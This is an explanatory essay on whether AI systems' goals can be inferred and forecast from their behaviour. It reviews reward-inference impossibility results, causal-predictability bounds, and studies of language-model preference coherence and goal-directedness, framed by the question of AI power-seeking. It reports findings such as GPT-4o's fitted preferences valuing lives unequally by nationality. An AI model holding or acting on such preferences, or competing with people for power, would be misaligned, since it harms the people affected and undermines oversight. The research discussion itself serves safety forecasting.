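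An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers. They are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They would compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other. So to predict whether an AI system will try to take power from people, we need to know whether what it wants conflicts with what they want.

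## How far past behaviour determines future behaviour

The obvious way to find out what an AI system wants is to watch what it does. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes an agent's choices and looks for a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, that would explain them. If the agent never makes mistakes, an observer who watches it choose in enough different environments can in principle work out its reward function, except for the zero point and unit.

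If an observer can't rule out that an agent makes mistakes, the agent's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this by dividing the agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour the two produce together. The proof takes one line, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the agent's actual behaviour whatever the reward function is.

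### A driver and her mirror image

Suppose your friend is driving you to the airport and comes to a junction. The three roads would leave her 3, 5 or 8 miles from the airport, and she takes the first. Here are two explanations:

| What she wants | Score at 3 miles | Score at 5 miles | Score at 8 miles | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To be near the airport | −3 | −5 | −8 | Takes the highest score |
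| To be far from the airport | 3 | 5 | 8 | Takes the lowest score |

She could also want to be far from the airport and get every decision exactly backwards. This explanation fits every turn she will ever make, even though it sounds absurd. Watching her for longer wouldn't rule it out, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

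A forecaster with that much knowledge doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because both predict the same turn at the next junction. But their predictions can differ if the driver changes. After somebody corrects her mistakes, she will carry on to the airport if she wants to be near it, and turn round if she doesn't. Forecasts about AI often concern changes like this, because developers improve their systems and the systems may learn to correct themselves. The right explanation also matters to a forecaster who has seen only some of the driver's choices and hopes to predict the rest from her goal.

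Anyone who wants to help her has a bigger problem, because if they know nothing about her planner, they can't rule out any reward function. Whatever they do, the result measured by some of these functions will fall short of the best one by at least half the maximum possible amount.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding just two minus signs turns a sensible explanation of the driver into its mirror image, so the two programs are almost equally long.

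Some explanations that nobody would accept are also very short:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply produces the behaviour.
- The agent gets a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and it maximizes its immediate reward. This is much like the utility function that Shah gave the twitching robot.
- The agent loses a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and it minimizes its immediate reward.

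Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the behaviour. These explanations contain hardly anything else, so no other explanation can be much shorter. The argument assumes a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, take little space. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanations people find reasonable are longer than these empty ones. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, can influence how much they will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify its strength in each case. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied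 Allais's problem in 1974, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the other side.

This part of the argument is less secure. If a person's goals and biases produce their behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might calculate it from those goals and biases. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as the empty ones, but its mirror image would still be equally short.

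People still work out each other's goals constantly, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. We have less reason to trust those assumptions for an AI system. But developers know what reward they trained the system on, and nobody knows the equivalent about a person. Knowing the reward rules out the mirror image in most cases, though training can also produce unintended goals, as it did in the tomato-watering agent.

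### The same choice from different beliefs

Even if an agent makes no mistakes, its goals can be hard to infer from its choices, because those choices also depend on what it believes. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and he can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them. Her call is rational in both cases, even though the two goals are opposites.

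So to infer Alice's goal you have to know what she believes. Conversely, you may know an agent's goal but not its beliefs, a case that Bellot and colleagues examine. They assume that an AI system has an internal model of what causes what and maximizes expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the observer knows the system's utility function and has unlimited records of its decisions, the circumstances and the results, and that the system has tried every available act at least some of the time.

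A system is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for everything that could follow from each of its decisions there. A grounded system knows what happens in that environment, but it may be wrong about why. When something changes, the system is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one act, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability is useful if she can rule out a dangerous act.

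### Two treatments and a second drug

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. There are five equally common types of patient, who differ in hidden traits such as their fitness and their attitude to health. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works, and how often it works in patients with high or low blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure high. Here are two models it might have:

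| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Without drug: treatment 0 | Without drug: treatment 1 | With drug, model A: treatment 0 | With drug, model A: treatment 1 | With drug, model B: treatment 0 | With drug, model B: treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Fails | Works | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |
| 2 | Low | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| 3 | Low | Works | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
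| 4 | High | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| 5 | Low | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works | Works | Fails |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The models agree about everything that happens without the drug, so they produce identical records, and nobody can tell from those records which model the AI has. With the drug, an AI that uses model A expects treatment 1 to work 80 per cent of the time and treatment 0 to work 20 per cent, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI that uses model B expects treatment 1 to work 40 per cent of the time and treatment 0 to work 80 per cent, so it chooses treatment 0.

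The drug changes nothing for the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already high. According to the records, treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. We don't know how the other 60 per cent would respond if their blood pressure were high. The AI must therefore expect treatment 1 to work for between 40 and 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20 and 80 per cent.

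In the worst case for treatment 1, which model B predicts, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent, so treatment 1's advantage is −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, treatment 0 works for 20 per cent and treatment 1 for everyone, so treatment 0's advantage is −0.8. Without any records, both worst-case advantages would be −1. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's advantage is positive even in the worst case. Neither advantage is, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

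### When the records are enough

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this reasoning into a test. Suppose an intervention sets certain variables to fixed values, as the drug does with blood pressure. The observer can rule out an act if some other act would do better even on the least favourable assumptions. In the simplest case, where the AI knows nothing in particular about the patient in front of it, the least favourable assumptions are that whenever the intervention changes something, the other act fails and the act she wants to rule out succeeds. If she can't rule out any act this way, she can't rule out any at all, because for any act and any given alternative, there are internal models that fit all the records and make the act better than that alternative.

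The test is easiest to pass when the intervention changes little. Suppose treatment 1 still works for everyone with naturally high blood pressure and treatment 0 for half of them, but such patients make up a larger share of the records:

| Share with high blood pressure already | Treatment 1 works for | Treatment 0 works for | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40–100% | 20–80% | −0.40 |
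| 60% | 60–100% | 30–70% | −0.10 |
| 80% | 80–100% | 40–60% | +0.20 |
| 90% | 90–100% | 45–55% | +0.35 |

With a share of 80 per cent, the AI must choose treatment 1 whatever its model is. Because there are only two treatments, ruling out treatment 2 tells the observer which one the AI will choose, so the AI is also strongly predictable. She can rule out treatment 2 once the share passes two thirds. If the share were half or less, she couldn't rule out either treatment, even if one always worked for these patients and the other never did.

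The observer can also make better predictions if the AI has learned from several environments. Suppose a new hospital will fix both diet and blood pressure. In the ordinary records, only 40 per cent of patients have the combination that the hospital will impose. But if the AI has also learned from a trial that fixed everyone's diet, and 80 per cent of those patients had high blood pressure, the observer is ignorant about only 20 per cent of cases instead of 60. Bellot and colleagues prove that records from such trials never make the bounds worse. Richens and Everitt showed that an AI that coped with every local change to its environment must have learned the true causes. The observer could then predict that it would choose whatever was really best.

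The theorem gives a pessimistic result because it allows every model that fits the records, however strange. It doesn't show that an observer who expects the AI to generalize in an ordinary way will usually be wrong. She could instead assign each model a probability, an approach Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have used to bound the probability that an AI does harm. But models A and B fit the records equally well, so more data from the old environment won't change their relative probability. Her forecast would depend on which model she thought more plausible before seeing any data.

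### Vaguer changes and less perfect agents

Sometimes nobody can specify what has changed. Suppose the AI learns that something new influences patients' blood pressure, but not what it is or does. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer then can't rule out any act, whatever the records contain. She may be able to rule some out if she and the AI know how common high blood pressure is in the new population. Bellot and colleagues consider moving the AI from young patients, 40 per cent of whom had high blood pressure, to older patients, 90 per cent of whom do. The bound they give for this case is cruder and may fail to exclude some acts that the observer could rule out.

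They also relax the assumption that the AI has learned the true probabilities. If its probability for any event could be off by up to 0.1, the worst cases become somewhat worse. The AI may also pursue its own measure of health instead of the marker that the observer records. The observer still learns something if she knows that the AI's measure agrees with the marker in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the marker shows a healthy patient, but she would learn nothing without any knowledge of how the two measures are related.

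| What the observer assumes | Worst-case advantage of treatment 1 | Worst-case advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is grounded and the drug makes blood pressure high | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but its probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but it pursues its own measure of health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The AI is grounded and 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure | −0.55 | −1 |
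| The AI is grounded and something unknown affects blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

An AI with limited computation may also fail to notice small differences between acts. If it reliably rejects a treatment only when the alternative is better by more than some margin, we need the worst-case advantage to exceed that margin to predict its choice. When 80 per cent of patients already have high blood pressure, treatment 1 is better by at least 0.2. We can then predict the choice of an AI with a margin of 0.1, but not of one with a margin of 0.25.

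All these results assume that there are no causal loops, so the bounds may be unreliable where there is feedback. They also don't cover an AI whose developers have trained it never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility. Such a rule might make the AI easier to predict, but the observer would need evidence that the AI still follows it in the new environment.

### Beliefs about fairness and harm

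Observers may want to know whether an AI believes its decisions are unfair or harmful, as well as what it will decide. On one definition, a decision is fair to someone if it would have turned out equally well for them had they belonged to a different group. Suppose an AI's decisions turn out well for 70 per cent of the people in one group. The AI might believe that, if the same people had belonged to the other group, its decisions would have turned out well for anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of them, a difference of between −70 and +30 points. Bellot and colleagues prove that this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. An observer therefore can't show from behaviour alone that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are even close to fair.

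The result depends on the definition. Behaviour does narrow the range if we instead ask what the AI expects when someone's group changes and everything else about them stays the same. Behaviour also limits how much harm the AI can believe it does. A decision harms someone, in this sense, if the default decision would have turned out better for them. In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 1 fails for 40 per cent of patients. An AI that knows this can't believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms more than 40 per cent of them, because nobody for whom treatment 1 works would have done better on treatment 0.

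### What evidence from inside could add

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that we might learn what Alice wants by looking at how she decides. Suppose she is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, which suggests she wants the money. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half, which suggests she wants Bob to win. Both versions call in this hand, but an observer who reads the code can tell them apart.

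This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the parts of a brain or a neural network have no labels. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of a human brain wouldn't be enough without a rule for getting from the brain's state to the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that he was about to publish a post on this issue.

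An observer who learned even part of a system's causal model could predict much more without any new records of its behaviour. In models A and B, hidden traits influence both a patient's blood pressure and how they respond to treatment. Suppose she discovered that the medical AI's model contains no such shared cause. Under that model, the responses of patients with naturally high blood pressure would show how anyone would respond if their blood pressure were high. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so the model would give success rates of 100 and 50 per cent with the drug. She could then predict that the AI will choose treatment 1, whereas before she could rule out nothing.

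Bellot and colleagues (2025) prove a result that needs a weaker assumption. Suppose hidden traits do link blood pressure and response to treatment, but the link disappears once you account for a recorded variable such as age. The bounds then become strictly tighter, though not necessarily tight enough to rule out a treatment. Bellot and colleagues assume that the real environment has this structure and that somebody tells the AI, so that it updates its model. An observer who found the same structure inside the AI could tighten the bounds in the same way, even if the AI was mistaken about the world.

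Researchers can already find some of what a network represents. Bellot and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which Kenneth Li and others trained a model on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to predict legal moves in positions it hadn't seen. To forecast what the medical AI will do, though, an observer would have to know both whether it represents blood pressure and what it predicts would happen if a drug changed only the patient's blood pressure.

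## How consistent the preferences of language models are

An observer can put thousands of choices to a language model and check whether the answers are consistent, instead of waiting for its behaviour to reveal its preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with more than twenty models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question was a forced choice, in which they showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes pick "A" or "B" whatever the options are.

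The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the models could have failed the consistency test, whereas Shah's recipe makes any behaviour count as consistent. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of trios of outcomes. The largest models had them in less than 1 per cent of trios.

### Turning answers into utilities

A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question, so a simple ranking won't describe it exactly. Mazeika and colleagues use a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The model behaves as if it drew a fresh utility for both outcomes every time and picked the higher. The chance that it picks x over y is then

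P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak, a horse and $10 have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 1/2. The model should then pick the kayak over the horse 84 per cent of the time, the horse over the $10 equally often, and the kayak over the $10 about 98 per cent of the time. If it picked the kayak over the $10 only 60 per cent of the time, these means and variances would be wrong. Some sets of answers don't fit any means and variances well.

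Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of each model's answers and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. The researchers also trained a simple formula to estimate an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity while it read the description. In larger models, these estimates predicted choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers, which suggests that those models represent something like the ranking internally. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, or placed the questions after long stretches of computer code.

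It is harder to tell whether the preferences are complete. The researchers found that larger models were more decisive, and took this as a sign of completeness. But an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between many options, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it can't compare the two options.

In an example from *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and some money. When the amount was $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money at $10,000 and always took the car at $1,000. The paper concludes that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and answered "A" to express this, and it shows that counting such answers as an even split improves the fit. But GPT-4o may instead have had a gap in its preferences, meaning that it couldn't compare the money with the car. Thornley's test for a gap is to improve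 one option slightly. If GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000, it should have taken $3,001 over the car. If it would still have answered "A" at $2,500 and at $3,500, it may have had a gap. An extra $7,000 is too large an improvement to distinguish a gap from indifference.

### Gambles and delays

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities by offering gambles. Mazeika and colleagues inferred these gaps without gambles, from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. To check whether the two methods agree, they also had the models compare gambles with other outcomes and fitted a utility to each gamble. They then compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the gamble's possible outcomes, which expected utility theory requires it to equal.

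The average error was smaller in models that did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be the average of its utilities for each Democrat who might win, weighted by their chances of winning. These results favour expected utility, but a small average error could still hide the pattern that Allais found, because the choices he studied depend on a one in a hundred chance of getting nothing.

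The team's results on delayed rewards are less favourable. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years, and worked out how fast the value of money fell with the delay. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o closely, and it fitted larger models better than smaller ones. On such a curve, x dollars in n months might be worth x/(1 + 0.1n) dollars now. A model with this curve would choose $1,000 now over $1,500 in six months, which is worth only $938. But it would choose $1,500 in thirty months (worth $375) over $1,000 in twenty-four (worth $294). If it kept the same curve, it would switch to the $1,000 after two years, when that sum became available immediately. An exponential curve, on which value falls by the same percentage every month, never causes such a reversal, but it fitted the larger models worse.

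Mazeika and colleagues emphasize that a hyperbolic curve gives a lot of weight to the distant future. They don't discuss preference reversals, and they didn't test whether the models would switch after two years. Their main analysis also excludes any model whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. Still, more capable models evidently don't come closer to the textbook standard in every respect.

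### Seven versions of the same outcome

Knowing a model's utilities for 500 outcomes may not be enough to predict its preferences about another. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences carry over to altered versions of the outcomes on Mazeika's list. They took 100 of these outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, changing one feature, such as the depth of a recession. The versions run from worst to best, with the original as version 4. The models then chose between each version and each of the same 30 other outcomes, with twenty trials for every pair, half in each order.

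If a model is consistent, improving an outcome should never make it less likely to win. For each model, Ajayi and colleagues drew 3,000 curves, one for every combination of an outcome and a comparison, and counted how many never fell. Here are two curves that they use to explain the test:

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
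| Fails | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The second curve fails because version 5 wins slightly less often than version 4. On average, across 16 configurations of models, only 59.5 per cent of curves passed. These are the results for the three sizes of GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and on. The last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend:

| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, off | Clear trend, on |
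|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more consistent but size doesn't. The smallest model with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it, and Mini beat Standard both times. They suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent.

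The evidence that reasoning makes preferences more consistent is mixed. A flat curve passes the test because it never falls. If a model always prefers the comparison, for example, the outcome wins no trials in any of its seven versions. The model passes, but the result doesn't show whether it noticed the improvements. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a clear trend, so part of its benefit may come from flatter curves. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate of any model, 80.1 per cent, and the lowest share of clear trends, 58 per cent. Reasoning made little difference to Nemotron-3-Super and lowered the pass rate of GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

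The test is also very strict, because a curve has six steps and a single dip fails it. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean that about 92 per cent of steps went the right way. The figure would be about 80 per cent for Nano without reasoning and about 95 per cent for Mini with reasoning. Most curves follow a general direction. In 95 per cent of cases, knowing which version a model was shown helped to predict its choices, even on comparisons the researchers had held back.

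### Whether a dip is a contradiction

Ajayi and colleagues describe a model that fails their test as having intransitive preferences, because it prefers the improved outcome to the original and the original to the comparison, but the comparison to the improved outcome. Some dips in the curve do reflect such a circle, but Thurstone's formula shows that the one in their sample curve might not. Suppose the original has a mean utility of 1 and the comparison a mean of 0, both with a variance of 1/2. The model then picks the original over the comparison 84 per cent of the time. Now suppose the improved outcome has a higher mean, 1.2, but the model judges it less steadily, with a variance of 3/2. The model picks it over the original 56 per cent of the time, but over the comparison only 80 per cent of the time. The curve dips from 84 to 80 per cent even though the model usually picks whichever outcome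 has the higher mean. A model could therefore fit Mazeika's utilities perfectly, have no circular preferences, and still fail many of Ajayi's tests.

That probably doesn't explain all the failures. Ajayi and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose their words, to zero. At that setting, a model tends to give the same answer each time it sees the same question, so most win rates should be close to 0, 1/2 or 1. A dip would usually mean that the model had reversed its answer in at least one of the two orders, not that its judgement had changed slightly.

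People may also object that AI systems wrote and checked the test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the altered versions, human reviewers picked out 35 sets that needed revising, and GPT-5.5 checked all 146 sets. In one check, it looked for steps that changed something other than the intended feature. Only nine sets passed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive sets unless they failed a different check, so some of the 100 sets in the final test may vary more than the intended feature.

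But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they almost always agreed with the intended order. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99 per cent of the time, yet 59 per cent of its curves had a dip. Badly written versions can't explain most of these dips, because if the model prefers version 5 to version 4, for whatever reason, version 5 should do at least as well as version 4 against any other outcome.

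The comparison of topics depends more on the test items. Without reasoning, the models passed 68 per cent of the time on outcomes about life and species but only 38 per cent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less consistent on topics where the writers of their training text disagree. This is plausible, but there were only four sets about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

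### Choosing between investments

Outcomes like kayaks and recessions are hard to measure, so we can't easily say exactly how much better one should be than another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used investments that differ only in expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. Twelve models chose between these investments by outputting a single token, without reasoning first.

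A language model gives each possible next token a score, and text-generation software turns these scores into probabilities. The software uses the formula that Ortega and Braun derived from a penalty on information processing, with the scores as utilities and equal initial probabilities. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as reducing this penalty. When the model's developers have published its weights, researchers can read the scores instead of estimating them from repeated choices. Because the software always applies the formula, some set of utilities always fits the answer to a single question. Researchers can therefore detect inconsistency only when the same investment appears in different questions or under different labels.

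Buchanan and Foster report that the models did at or near perfectly on three tests. They preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, they ranked investments without circles, and their preferences shifted smoothly as the researchers changed the numbers. They did worse on two others:

- If options A and B are the same investment, a model should pick each equally often. Many models favoured one position or label.
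- If the researchers add a third investment that is worse than both A and B, the odds between A and B shouldn't change. Suppose a model picks A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. With C on the list, it might pick A 72 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 4 per cent. It still ranks A above B, but the odds have doubled from 1.5 to 3.

So the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, but their strength depends on how the question presents the options. Buchanan and Foster point out that this presentation affects what a model chooses only when two options are nearly equal. It matters more for methods like Thurstone's, which derive utilities from the odds, because the gaps between the utilities will partly reflect the layout of the question.

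Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another 12 and 20 per cent. A model prefers the first if β is above about 1.67, and the second if β is lower. All twelve models were averse to risk, but by different amounts, so two models could recommend different portfolios to the same customer. The researchers then retrained one open model to have particular values of β, and its choices closely matched those values. Developers can apparently train a model to have a stable attitude to risk, at least for choices like these. But these choices are unusually simple because each investment is described by only two numbers, and a model that is consistent about them may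 not be consistent about anything else.

### Offering models what they prefer

Some of the preferences researchers have found are disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The danger depends on whether such preferences affect what models do when nobody is asking them to compare outcomes.

As a first step, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far more often than chance if there are many paintings, but these are still only stated choices.

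Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They began by repeating the forced-choice method with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were either policies or numbers of people or animals saved from death. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never less than 0.889. This replicates Mazeika's main finding on different models, though the task may have been easier, because a model can make many of these choices consistently just by preferring to save more lives.

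They then gave each model four kinds of writing task: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the task and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged which piece was better.

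The researchers used the same method to test other ways of influencing the models. The last column counts how many of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement:

| Compared prompts | How often the first produced better work | Clear improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward against dispreferred reward | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
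| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | – |

For rewards, the 95 per cent interval runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect is probably much smaller than that of telling a model to try hard. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated reward. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

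Telling the models to try hard improved their work, but offering them something good worked no better than offering nothing. Neither result fits an expected utility maximizer for which effort has no downside. It should already do its best for any outcome it considers good, even a small one, so telling it to try hard shouldn't help, and it should do better work when offered something good than when offered nothing.

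The models also may not have believed that the sponsor would fund anything. They did worse work when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, which partly answers this objection because it shows that they weren't ignoring the promise. However, Zhou and Ackerman deliberately chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Such training could make a model hold back whenever its instructions mention a harmful cause, even if it doesn't believe anyone will fund it. An experiment in which the outcomes really happened would be more convincing. Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models.

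### What the fitted utilities are good for

These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Three outcomes picked at random from a list that runs from kayaks to asteroid strikes will usually be far apart in value, so a model can rank them without circles even if its judgement is unsteady. Ajayi's test compares versions that are close together, where a small influence from the wording can reverse the answer. Buchanan and Foster found the same division in a cleaner setting, where the order of preferences was steady but their strength was not. The tests also set different standards. If each of six steps had a 94.4 per cent chance of going the right way, all six would do so only 71 per cent of the time.

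The apparent effect of scale is harder to explain. Mazeika and colleagues compared models from several developers and found that the more capable ones were more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend, and in their test an eight-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than GPT-5.4 when neither used reasoning. Larger models may be better at ranking very different outcomes but no less sensitive to small changes. But neither study varied size while holding training constant, so differences in training could explain either pattern.

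Zhou and Ackerman's result concerns whether models act on their preferences, which is separate from consistency, since an agent could have a perfectly consistent ranking and never act on it. They cite *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (2026), by Katarina Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did their tasks. Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict what a model will choose or recommend better than they predict how hard it will work.

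It is also unclear whose preferences forced choice measures. Mazeika and colleagues asked a Llama model to answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to those answers too. The model's rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The model could evidently produce organized preferences for whichever person it imitated. Without such an instruction, a model's answers may describe the assistant its developers trained it to be, and may predict well what it does in that role. But if a single sentence in the instructions can change the ranking, a forecaster can't assume that a ranking measured in one role will apply in another.

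## How consistently AI systems pursue goals when they act

A forced choice shows which outcome a model picks, but not whether the model would keep working towards that outcome during a long task, or do the same on another attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks to study the ways capable AI systems fail. An expected utility maximizer with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way every time, because it keeps choosing whatever best serves that goal. An AI that is a "hot mess" fails differently each time. The paper's example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, but starts reading French poetry instead and causes a meltdown.

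### Splitting error in two

The study divides a model's error on a task like this:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its results vary but average out to the correct one.

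Suppose a coding model's program passes a test in 24 out of 30 attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.8, so the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.2. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of the error, here 80 per cent. For any single pass-or-fail test that a model sometimes fails, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A high figure for a set of tests therefore means that most of the failures are on tests the model can pass on another attempt.

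Error-incoherence can also rise while a model becomes more consistent:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Larger model | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 80% |

Someone who saw only the last column might think the larger model was more erratic, but its variance is about two thirds lower.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing bugs in real software, and answering questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. The models attempted each task at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the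 prompt.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and in the coding tasks it rose with the number of actions. More mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence, although one commenter on LessWrong thought these results were trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. If a model's pass rate on a test falls from 90 to 10 per cent, its error-incoherence also falls from 90 to 10 per cent, because the model now usually fails.

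Models reason for longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had higher error-incoherence.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the models. A short argument may be able to make only one wrong answer look plausible, whereas a longer one could do so for several. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time in both short and long attempts. When it is wrong, it always gives the same answer in short attempts, but in long ones it gives three different wrong answers equally often. Error-incoherence, measured using squared distance, is then 40 per cent for the short attempts and 60 per cent for the long ones.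 This may well explain some of the multiple-choice results, but it doesn't easily apply to the coding tasks, where each test has only two possible results.

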